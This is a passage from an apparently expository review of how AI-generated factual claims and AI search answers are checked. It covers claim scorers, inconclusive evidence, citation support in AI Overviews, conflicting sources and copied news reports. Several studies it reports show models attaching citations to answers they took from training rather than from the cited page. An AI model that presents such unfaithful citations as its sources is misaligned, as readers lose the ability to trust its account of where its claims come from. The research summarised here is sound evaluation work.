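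Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. They agreed on only 78% of them, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose those rates hold for a biography with 28 claims, of which VeriScore accepts 12 and rejects 16, for a score of 43%. About 5 or 6 of the rejected claims would actually be supported, so the true score would be around 62%.

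### When no page mentions the claim

Many wrong rejections come from treating unconfirmed claims as false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from AI answers against Google results. The judges rated 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Claims were nearly always inconclusive because the results didn't cover some part of them. VeriScore groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported", but the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in that group.

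*LLMpedia* distinguishes false claims from claims for which it finds no evidence. Wikipedia has an article on only 57% of the subjects that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose to write about. For the others, the project searches 133 websites that it considers reliable, using only the subject's name, so that a false detail in the AI's article can't steer the search towards pages that repeat it. According to *LLMpedia*'s September 2026 paper, the search found no usable evidence for 28.2% of the subjects missing from Wikipedia. A checker that counted a lack of evidence as proof that a claim was false would reject every claim about those subjects, including any true ones.

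The treatment of inconclusive claims has a large effect on the score. In a random sample checked against Wikipedia, 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% were inconclusive. The model therefore appears wrong about a third of the time if inconclusive claims count as errors, and about 2% of the time if they are left out. Neither figure is its true error rate, because some of the inconclusive claims are facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover and others are surely inventions, and there isn't enough evidence to separate them. In one article, about the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and didn't cover the other six. The curated websites supported five of those six.

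A human reviewed 33 claims from each of the three groups and found only 24 contradicted claims in the whole sample, so at least 9 of the 33 claims the program had marked as contradicted were mistakes.

Silence can still be evidence when a page would almost certainly mention the claim if it were true. Suppose a reader thinks a statement about Ingrid Falk is 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and finds that a long article about her doesn't mention it. If the statement is false, the article will be silent. If it is true, the chance of silence depends on the kind of fact:

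- An article would mention her clock repairs perhaps one time in ten, so silence has a probability of 0.9. The odds become 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 to 1, and the statement is still 78% likely to be true.
- An article would mention a Nobel Prize at least 95 times in 100, so silence has a probability of 0.05 or less. The odds become 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to 1, and the probability falls to about 17%.

Min and colleagues found both kinds. Perplexity AI listed *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other, which is a fairly good reason to doubt the credit. It also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charity. His page doesn't mention this either, but an encyclopedia could easily leave it out. The annotators marked both claims as not supported. "Inconclusive" is the better default for a checker, because the stronger conclusion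 requires a judgement about how complete the source is, and a program that relies on that judgement should state it.

### Events too recent for any page

News is hard to check this way because a true report may be the first text about an event. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), GPT-4o wrote news stories, each built around something untrue, and then checked 697 claims from them. Without a search engine, it gave no verdict on 45% of the claims and a wrong one on 4.7%. With Google results, it left only 16% undecided, but wrong verdicts rose to 13%. Most of the wrong verdicts came from irrelevant search results.

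The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because about three-quarters of all the claims in the test were false, which made guessing "false" a good strategy. A program that called every claim false would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o with the search results. Guessing "false" would work badly on accurate reports of this morning's events. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a better one would still find nothing when no relevant page exists.

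Here too, how strongly an empty search counts against a claim depends on the event. One of the invented stories reported a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. News sites would have covered a real eruption within minutes, so an empty search is close to a refutation. Another claim was about a free rave in a particular park in Watertown, which could well take place without leaving any trace a search engine would find. Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% of those from national and international stories. Yao and colleagues conclude that a person may need to check such claims, for instance by phoning the organiser.

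### Whether longer evidence or larger models help

If a program searches more widely and gives the model everything it finds, the right passage is more likely to be included but also easier to overlook. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured the second effect in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They placed the evidence about a claim at eleven points in a filler text, Wikipedia's article on llamas, and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. They then had five open models classify the claim as supported or refuted.

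Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was usually highest when the evidence was near the beginning or the end. On one set of claims about Wikipedia topics, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time without any evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the same evidence in the middle of the longest text, it was right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B was right between 70% and 84% of the time on these claims wherever the evidence was, against 64% without it. The best models of late 2026 are probably even less affected by length and position, but a checker should still put its most relevant passages first.

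Another option is to use more computation to read the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* For each of 300 real claims, they gave every system the same mix of evidence collected by human annotators and passages written for other claims. No system could search, so any difference in results came from how the systems read the passages.

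| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| A larger model of the same family, with 27 billion | 156 |
| The small model asked five times, majority verdict | 196 |
| A "tribunal" of several roles, six versions | 153–164 |
| The small model, overruled whenever its tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

In the tribunal, two models quote passages for or against the claim. A program checks that the quotations are real, and another model, the auditor, reads them without knowing which side they are meant to support. The program then uses the remaining quotations to reach a verdict, or gives no verdict. The tribunals did poorly on their own because they reached no verdict on almost half the claims. Combining the small model with its tribunal improved results about as much as asking the small model five times, at a similar cost.

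The larger model's low score is more surprising. It answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, against 93 for the small one, but when it did decide, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). One claim named two men who had each received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small model accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, and the larger one did not. The larger model's answer is defensible, so part of the gap reflects a stricter standard. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed their instructions with the small model, and they ran every model in compressed form with its reasoning switched off. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the leading models would do, but it is a reason to test a larger model before assuming it is a better checker.

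A second check by a different company's model wasn't independent either. The larger model and Google's Gemma 4 were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

The researchers then removed the real evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. The right response was usually to give no verdict, but the systems they tested still decided 7% to 14% of the claims. In one case, the small model's tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It accurately quoted a passage about an unrelated story that mentioned "a prank website called React 365", and concluded from this that the vegan claim came from a prank website. Most verdicts given without the evidence matched the human label, perhaps because the models had memorized the answer or because some passages happened to be relevant. A quotation attached to a verdict therefore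 shows that the text exists, but a reader still has to check that it is about the claim.

### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time can also miss an error even when every verdict is correct. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked an AI model for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim is true of one of them, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two men into one.

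To see how common this is, they collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share and had models write a biography for each from search results. They also changed the scoring to group all the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, find the page that best fits the group, and check the whole group against that page alone. For two of the models, human annotators using this method gave scores 8 to 16 points lower than the ordinary FActScore. The models date from 2023, and newer ones probably confuse namesakes less often. But any program that checks each claim against whichever page supports it still has this weakness, and grouping the claims would have caught the wrong Ingrid Falk.

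Grouping doesn't help when the reader infers the false part. Suppose the chatbot had written "Falk took over the laboratory in 1970. Two years later it closed." Both sentences may be true, but most readers will conclude that she ran it badly. If it closed because the university moved to a new building, that conclusion is false, but the program will check only the two dates and find both correct. Statements that spell out the connection are hard to check for a different reason. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this into smaller claims loses the point, and searching for it whole may not find a page that settles it.

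## Whether the pages cited by AI search support its answers

AI search tools such as Google's AI Overviews look for web pages before they write an answer, then link to some of them. Readers should be able to verify the answer quickly by opening the links, but only if the linked pages contain what the answer says. In two studies of AI Overviews from early 2026, more than half of the Overviews had at least one claim that the linked text didn't support.

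### How an answer gets its links

A language model writes the answer from the text of the pages the search found, and links appear beside or below its sentences. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found a median of eight links per AI Overview in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Many of these links lead to a particular passage on the page.

The model is supposed to answer only from the pages it is given, but it may use facts from its training instead. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether models leave out the link when they do this. It changed the answer in every passage that contained it, so a model that still gave the original answer must have taken it from training. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters attached a link to 187 of 199 answers from training (94%), and to 95% of the answers they took from the passages. None of the links on the answers from training could support them,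 because the passages now gave a different answer. These models are small and old, and real pages seldom contradict a model's training so directly, but a link is still poor evidence that the model used the page.

A model may also write its answer first and then look for a source to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested an ordinary model and three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a passage the model hadn't used, and the extra training didn't lower that rate.

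Such a link can still be useful to a reader. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes correct citations, where the page supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model actually used the page. If a model produced the 1986 opening date of Marley's museum from its training data and then linked to the Gleaner's front page, the citation would be correct but unfaithful, and the reader could still confirm the year. The link doesn't help if the closest page is only about the same subject, like Cedella Marley's photographs.

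Other links support only part of a sentence. *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a sentence about two devices that connect computers, which says that a hub repeats all the data it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The linked page supports the part about the hub, but the model added the part about the switch from memory. A reader who sees one link at the end will probably assume it covers both. The same thing happens when a model combines information from two pages in one sentence and links to only one of them.

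*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI Overviews with GPT-4o-mini using web search. The Overviews cited nearly twice as many pages but drew less from each, especially from social media and forum pages, so some of those links may add little evidence.

### Correct answers that the links don't confirm

The accuracy of an AI answer is a separate question from whether its links let a reader confirm it. In one example from the New York Times article on AI Overviews, the answer said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him. A reader who opened the link would have caught the error. In another example, the journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking of tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. A day later, Google's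 answer put him first and mentioned his win in a championship he had invented, and a reader who opened the source would have found the same false claim.

Oumi, the startup that tested AI Overviews for the Times, checked whether the answers were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published with one recorded answer each, and ran 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overviews with the recorded answers, and Oumi's own checker compared the Overviews' statements with the linked text. Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, when it used Gemini 3. But the Times reported that the links didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October.

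The company's own account, Webb's *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026), shows that these last two figures need some care. They come from only 158 questions, for which Oumi had usable Overviews and links in both rounds. They are also shares of all 158 Overviews, including the wrong ones:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
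| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from about 42% (37/89) to 60% (56/94). With 158 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Longer answers could explain part of it. If the newer model writes more sentences, it has more chances to include an unsupported one, even if each sentence is as well supported as before.

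Oumi judged an Overview's correctness only by its answer to the question asked, but it judged support for everything in the Overview. An Overview that gave the right year for Marley's museum but an invented ticket price would count as correct.

A Google spokesperson quoted by Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* rejected the study, objecting that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark is old and full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

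The errors in the benchmark probably matter least. A wrong recorded answer can make a correct Overview look wrong, but it doesn't affect whether the links support the text. Webb also replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA results on a version that Google corrected. The complaint about the questions is stronger, and Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon researcher whom Ortiz interviewed, called it "somewhat valid". SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during its construction, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Everyday searches are probably easier. Oumi checked its AI grader's support verdicts by hand on 25 accurate Overviews and found few mistakes, but that is a small sample for estimating a rate for the whole system.

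### Support on trending searches

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries from 19 subject areas into Google. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into claims and compare each claim with the full text of those pages. This gave verdicts on 98,020 claims.

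| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page states this. |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. The pages give the 2025 end time and the usual length. |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024. One page gives 2024, another 2023. |
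| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The pages describe a flyby without an orbit. |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. No cited page mentions AXS. |

The last three rows add up to the study's headline figure of 11.0% of claims unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7.0%.

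Some of these claims probably did have support. The researchers didn't download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48% of claims counted as supported, largely because the weather forecasts on the cited pages had changed before the program downloaded them.

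In other ways the study was lenient. It accepted a claim if any of the cited pages supported it, so a reader might have to search eight pages to find the evidence. It also counted the vaguer matches as support, even though the length of earlier ceremonies, for example, can't confirm the end time of the 2026 Oscars.

The unsupported claims were unevenly spread across Overviews. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 22% of Overviews (0.89¹³) would be fully supported, but 41.9% were. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

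Xu and colleagues scored websites' credibility from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings. Cited sites averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the first page of the same searches, though the gap disappeared under a different measure based on how news sites link to one another. But the credibility of the cited sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

This makes sense because the score describes the website, while support depends on what the model writes after reading it. The Gleaner's front page is an excellent source for the opening of Marley's museum, but a model could still link to it and give the wrong year, 1987. Choosing better sites makes supported claims more likely to be true, but it doesn't stop a model from adding claims that aren't on those sites.

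### Why the two studies give different rates

The 11% from Xu and colleagues is a share of claims and the 56% from Oumi is a share of whole Overviews, so the gap between them doesn't mean they conflict. The figures in the table are comparable because they are all based on the 1,609 Gemini 3 Overviews that Oumi could assess.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics, about half of them sports | Difficult factual questions |
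| Text the checker saw | Full cited pages, except social media | Only the linked passages |
| Claims per Overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with full support | 42% | At least 39% |

The shares of fully supported Overviews are close mostly by coincidence. Oumi found a much higher rate of unsupported claims, but the Overviews it checked had far fewer claims each.

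Several differences could explain why Oumi's rate per claim is three times as high. Its checker was given only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would reject a claim supported only by the next paragraph of the same page. This tests fairly whether the link takes the reader to the evidence, but it can understate how often the page contains it. Oumi also checked the text sentence by sentence, so a sentence with three facts fails if one of them lacks support, whereas Xu and colleagues would count two supported claims and one unsupported. The questions matter too, since the web has dozens of recent articles about last night's game but perhaps only one page about an obscure award. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

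Comparisons with older audits have the same problem. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements (cited by Huang, Goyal and colleagues). AI search has probably improved since then, but the gap between that figure and the 89% reported by Xu and colleagues also reflects different products, questions and rules for what counts as support.

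### Two checkers on the same claims

Support rates can differ widely even when the claims and the evidence are identical. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions by summarising Reddit posts and comments. They compared each of 2,000 claims from its answers with the comments the answer quoted, the comments it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar of the remaining comments in the same discussions.

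The checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and a second checker, GPT-4o-mini, found none for 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. They gave the same verdict on about 78% of the claims, compared with the 67% expected if they had rejected claims at random at those two rates. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these measurements can't establish the true rate of unsupported claims. It could be lower than 8.7%, since both checkers can make the same mistake.

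A published rate depends on the checker's errors as well as on the answers. If *u* is the true share of unsupported claims, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = *s* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*).

The fast checkers in Hobbs and Hinson's test catch about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 11% of supported ones. They would flag about 11% of claims even if every claim were supported. If a checker caught the same 67% but never flagged a supported claim, flagging 11% of claims would mean that about 16% were unsupported. So a published rate of 11% unsupported claims means little unless somebody has measured the checker's errors on similar text.

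In Xu and colleagues' study, two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts to measure its errors. They agreed with all 60 that had marked a claim as unsupported, so claims wrongly marked this way are unlikely to account for most of the study's 11%. However, the reviewers worked from the pages that the checker had matched to each claim, so they may have missed evidence that it had overlooked elsewhere.

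Comparing rates from a single checker is often safer than relying on any one rate. In the Reddit audit, answers about finance had the highest share of unsupported claims according to both checkers, although one put that share at 37.5% and the other at 13.5%. This is some reason to take the rise Oumi found between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 more seriously than either of its percentages. However, as with Vectara's leaderboard, a newer model that paraphrases more could look worse than it is.

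The answers also change when a question is repeated. Goyal and colleagues put each question to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, two runs used exactly the same posts only 42% of the time. When the posts were the same, the two answers were almost identical in nearly every case, so most of the variation came from the search. AI Overviews change even more from day to day. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages, so a reader who repeats a search to check yesterday's answer will usually get a different set of links.

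## When sources disagree, or repeat one another

The fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* began on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May. A Google search for its release date returned a page with the correct date and another that gave 30 May. An AI model given both pages wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and came out on 30 May, with a link for each date. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a bad response to conflicting pages. A checker that compared each date with its linked page would accept both.

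Showing the checker all the pages may not help. Checkers usually accept a claim if one passage supports it. That rule is sensible for a single trusted document, but on the web, a wider search is more likely to turn up a page that supports a false claim. If each page has an independent 5% chance of repeating a particular error, a search that returns ten pages will find support for the error about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

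*ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, avoids this by comparing each claim with each document separately and keeping all the verdicts. It can therefore show that two pages disagree, but it gives a conspiracy website as much weight as an authoritative reference work.

### Five kinds of conflict

How an answer should handle conflicting sources depends on why they conflict. Cattan and colleagues distinguished five situations and built a test set, CONFLICTS, to see how models handle them. It has 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently assigned each question to a situation, then settled their differences by discussion. A third then reviewed the result.

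| Situation | Example | Right response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another just April 1912. | Answer directly, without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? Bus lanes can make the bus faster, but a study found driving twice as fast in the US. | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
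| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages report benefits, while another advises diabetics against it. | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? The pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the wrong day. | Ignore the wrong page | 5 |

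Answers count as complementary if one person could agree with all of them. A reader can agree with all the pages on buses and cars, because the answer depends on the city.

The same distinctions matter when correcting a claim. "Public transport is faster than driving" needs the name of a city, and a count of countries needs a date. A claim that fasting helps diabetics needs to say who disputes it. Picking the right page and discarding the other is enough only when the conflict comes from misinformation. A checker that returns just "supported" or "contradicted" doesn't show which of these corrections to make.

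Reading the full sources also resolves some conflicts. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts in Google's results gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the years referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first car releases.

Cattan and colleagues warn that the counts in the table don't show how often ordinary searches run into conflicts, because their questions came from collections that were likely to produce disagreement. They suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines push bad pages down the results. This is plausible, but five cases from a chosen set of questions can't establish it.

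### Hedging in the wrong places

With an ordinary prompt, the models that Cattan and colleagues tested responded in the right way to between 59% and 68% of the questions. They had less trouble finding the facts, and when a question had one correct answer, their responses included it about 90% of the time.

The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, handled 83% of the complementary answers well and 78% of the cases without conflict, but only 36% of the conflicting opinions. When opinions conflicted, it tended to present one side, or to mention several and lean heavily towards one. When the pages agreed, or differed only because some were old, a common error was to express doubt or list several possible answers. A reader therefore can't tell from how confident an answer sounds whether the sources agree.

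When the researchers told Gemini which situation it was dealing with, it handled 88% of the conflicting opinions well. When they instead asked the model to name the situation itself before answering, it handled 73% well. That was still a large improvement over giving it neither kind of help, though its responses were slightly worse where there was no conflict. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are probably better at this. An AI model graded the responses, though it agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample of 100.

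### One agent per document

A model that reads many pages together may miss an answer that only one of them contains. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tried to prevent this by giving each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document. Another copy summarises the answers and explains which seem sound. The agents then see the summary and may revise their answers. The process ends after three rounds, or sooner if no agent changes its answer.

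In one example, the question is what year Michael Jordan was born. One document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, another is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956, and a third gives a false year, 1998. The right response gives both real years, explains which man each belongs to, and leaves out 1998.

The researchers tested the method on RAMDocs, a set of 500 such questions. Each question comes with five or six documents on average, and the number that support each valid answer varies. They made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one, and added some irrelevant pages. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

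The gains were small. Llama 3.3 got 34.4% of the questions right with the debate, against 32.6% when one model read everything at once. Qwen 2.5's score rose from 20.6% to 26.4%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 25% to 28%. The method helped more on an easier test with one correct answer per question, where it raised Llama's score from 27% to 43%.

Scores also fell as the number of false documents rose from one to three, though the debate still did better than the other methods. With three, more documents supported the false answer than either of the two correct ones, and an agent could defend its document only with the text itself or with what the model had learned in training. More discussion of the same documents can't replace a reason to trust one of them, and a careful human reader with only those documents might well choose the false answer too.

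### Adding up the evidence on each side

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the judgement into numbers. Its program, also called CoVer, uses a model to label each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. The model also scores the evidence from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well it matches on details such as names and dates, how reliable its source appears, and how much factual content it has. The average of these four scores is the evidence's quality.

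The program then adds up the quality scores on each side. Suppose two pages that support a claim score 0.4 each, and one that refutes it scores 0.9. The totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so the evidence counts against the claim. If the supporting total is higher, the model checks the supporting evidence again and rejects it if, for example, it only quotes a rumour.

To test CoVer, the researchers collected 33,686 posts from X on which users had written conflicting Community Notes, which are corrections or comments that other users rate for helpfulness. These ratings determined whether a post counted as supported or refuted. CoVer had the highest accuracy, 86.0%, compared with 82.8% for Confact, an earlier method that gives the model background on each source's credibility. The difference could be due to chance. Refuted posts made up 81.5% of the total, so a program that rejected every post would have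 been 81.5% accurate.

Confact had a higher balanced accuracy than CoVer, 76.1% against 64.5%. If the test had the same mix of posts as the whole collection, these figures imply that CoVer rejected about 99% of the refuted posts but accepted only about 30% of the supported ones, while Confact rejected about 87% and accepted about 65%. CoVer rejected more posts partly because it counts both ties and insufficient evidence as refutations. A platform that mainly wants to avoid endorsing falsehoods might tolerate this, but most people checking an AI answer would not want to lose 70% of its true claims.

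CoVer identified which notes other users had rated as helpful with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the next-best of the main rival methods. CoVer also beat Confact on accuracy and balanced accuracy on two sets of claims with conflicting web evidence. All the methods used GPT-4o, so the ranking might change with newer models.

Another weakness of CoVer's sum is that it counts a copied page as new evidence. If someone copies one of the supporting pages in the example to a third website, the claim's total rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the claim wins this step. The later check may still reject the claim, and CoVer gives low scores to text that just repeats a rumour, but a well-written copy can score as highly as the original.

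### What makes a page convincing to a model

Early research on this question mostly examined the content of pages. In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied the effects of relevance and style, and others found that models favour statements that appear often or match what the models learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) extended this research to who published the information.

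Researchers gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched to that user's version over the government's. When the researchers instead attributed a single copy to two social media users, the models stayed with the government. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' choices far more than adding people behind it. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

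The way a search tool divides its results can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, either as one record or as four records. Splitting the text raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. A long page that a program cuts into passages may therefore count for more than a short page with better evidence.

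Newer models vary widely in how much a source's track record affects their answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two contradictory sources, one of which had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in only four. They then swapped the two records and measured how often each model's choice changed with them. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the source with the better record 99% of the time, but the swap shifted its choices by only 33 points. GPT-5.4 always identified the better record, but its choices shifted by only 6 points. So a model that correctly identifies the more reliable source may still not favor it when answering.

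GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more strongly to whether reports came from separate evidence, shifting by 70 and 55 points. GPT-6 Sol shifted by less than 1 point in that test but by 42 points in another that arranged the reports differently. One test of this kind is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat shared sources elsewhere.

### How many sources ten pages are worth

Agreement between sources is good evidence only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a number, such as the size of a crowd, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger:

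σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

An average of *m* independent sources would have the variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources,

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler.

| Correlation of errors | 10 pages count as | 100 pages count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
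| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten pages count as only about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further pages will bring the total above two. Suppose a page is three times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and the reader starts with even odds. Ten independent pages that make the claim would raise the odds that it is true to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Ten pages with a correlation of 0.5 would raise them to only about 7 to 1.

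The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no claims. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. When the correlation is 0.3, the three count as 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. When it is 0.6, they count as 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

Nobody knows the correlation for a set of web pages, and it can differ from claim to claim. Two articles about a new drug may take the trial result from the same press release but include separate interviews with patients. It therefore helps to trace where each page got its information about the claim being checked. The grading rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) count reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release as one source. They count separate interviews,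 measurements or datasets as different sources, even if they concern the same event. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that agree after using the same model, texts or tools.

### Copied news reports

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles weren't in the sample. Of 150 pairs they examined, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared page text such as login notices.

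The researchers also wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked models whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after reading one report of each, and 71% after reading three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, another fairly small model, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted 64% after one report, and its rise to 76% could be due to chance.

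When given a note that the reprints were all one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. It had accepted 64% of them when it saw a single report, and three copies of one story should be about as convincing as one report. Gemini therefore seems to have treated the note as a reason to distrust the story, instead of counting the three reports as one. The note must also have made it reject true claims about invented people, since the models treated those almost exactly like the false ones.

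Shao and colleagues found a related problem when they told models to count each source only once. Their test had two sources with three reports each, and the prompt stated how closely the reports depended on one another. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they ignored two-thirds of the reports, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, which followed the instruction less closely, improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies. Counting each source once is correct when its reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they overlap only in part.

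Another approach is to remove copies before giving the articles to the model. In a test by Metales and colleagues that used real articles with inserted claims, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 points. But copies can be hard to recognise. Their text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that an AI model had rewritten in new words. Adding a check for names that an earlier story lacks caught most of the AI rewrites, but this check identified only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as another.

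### Planted pages and AI-written pages

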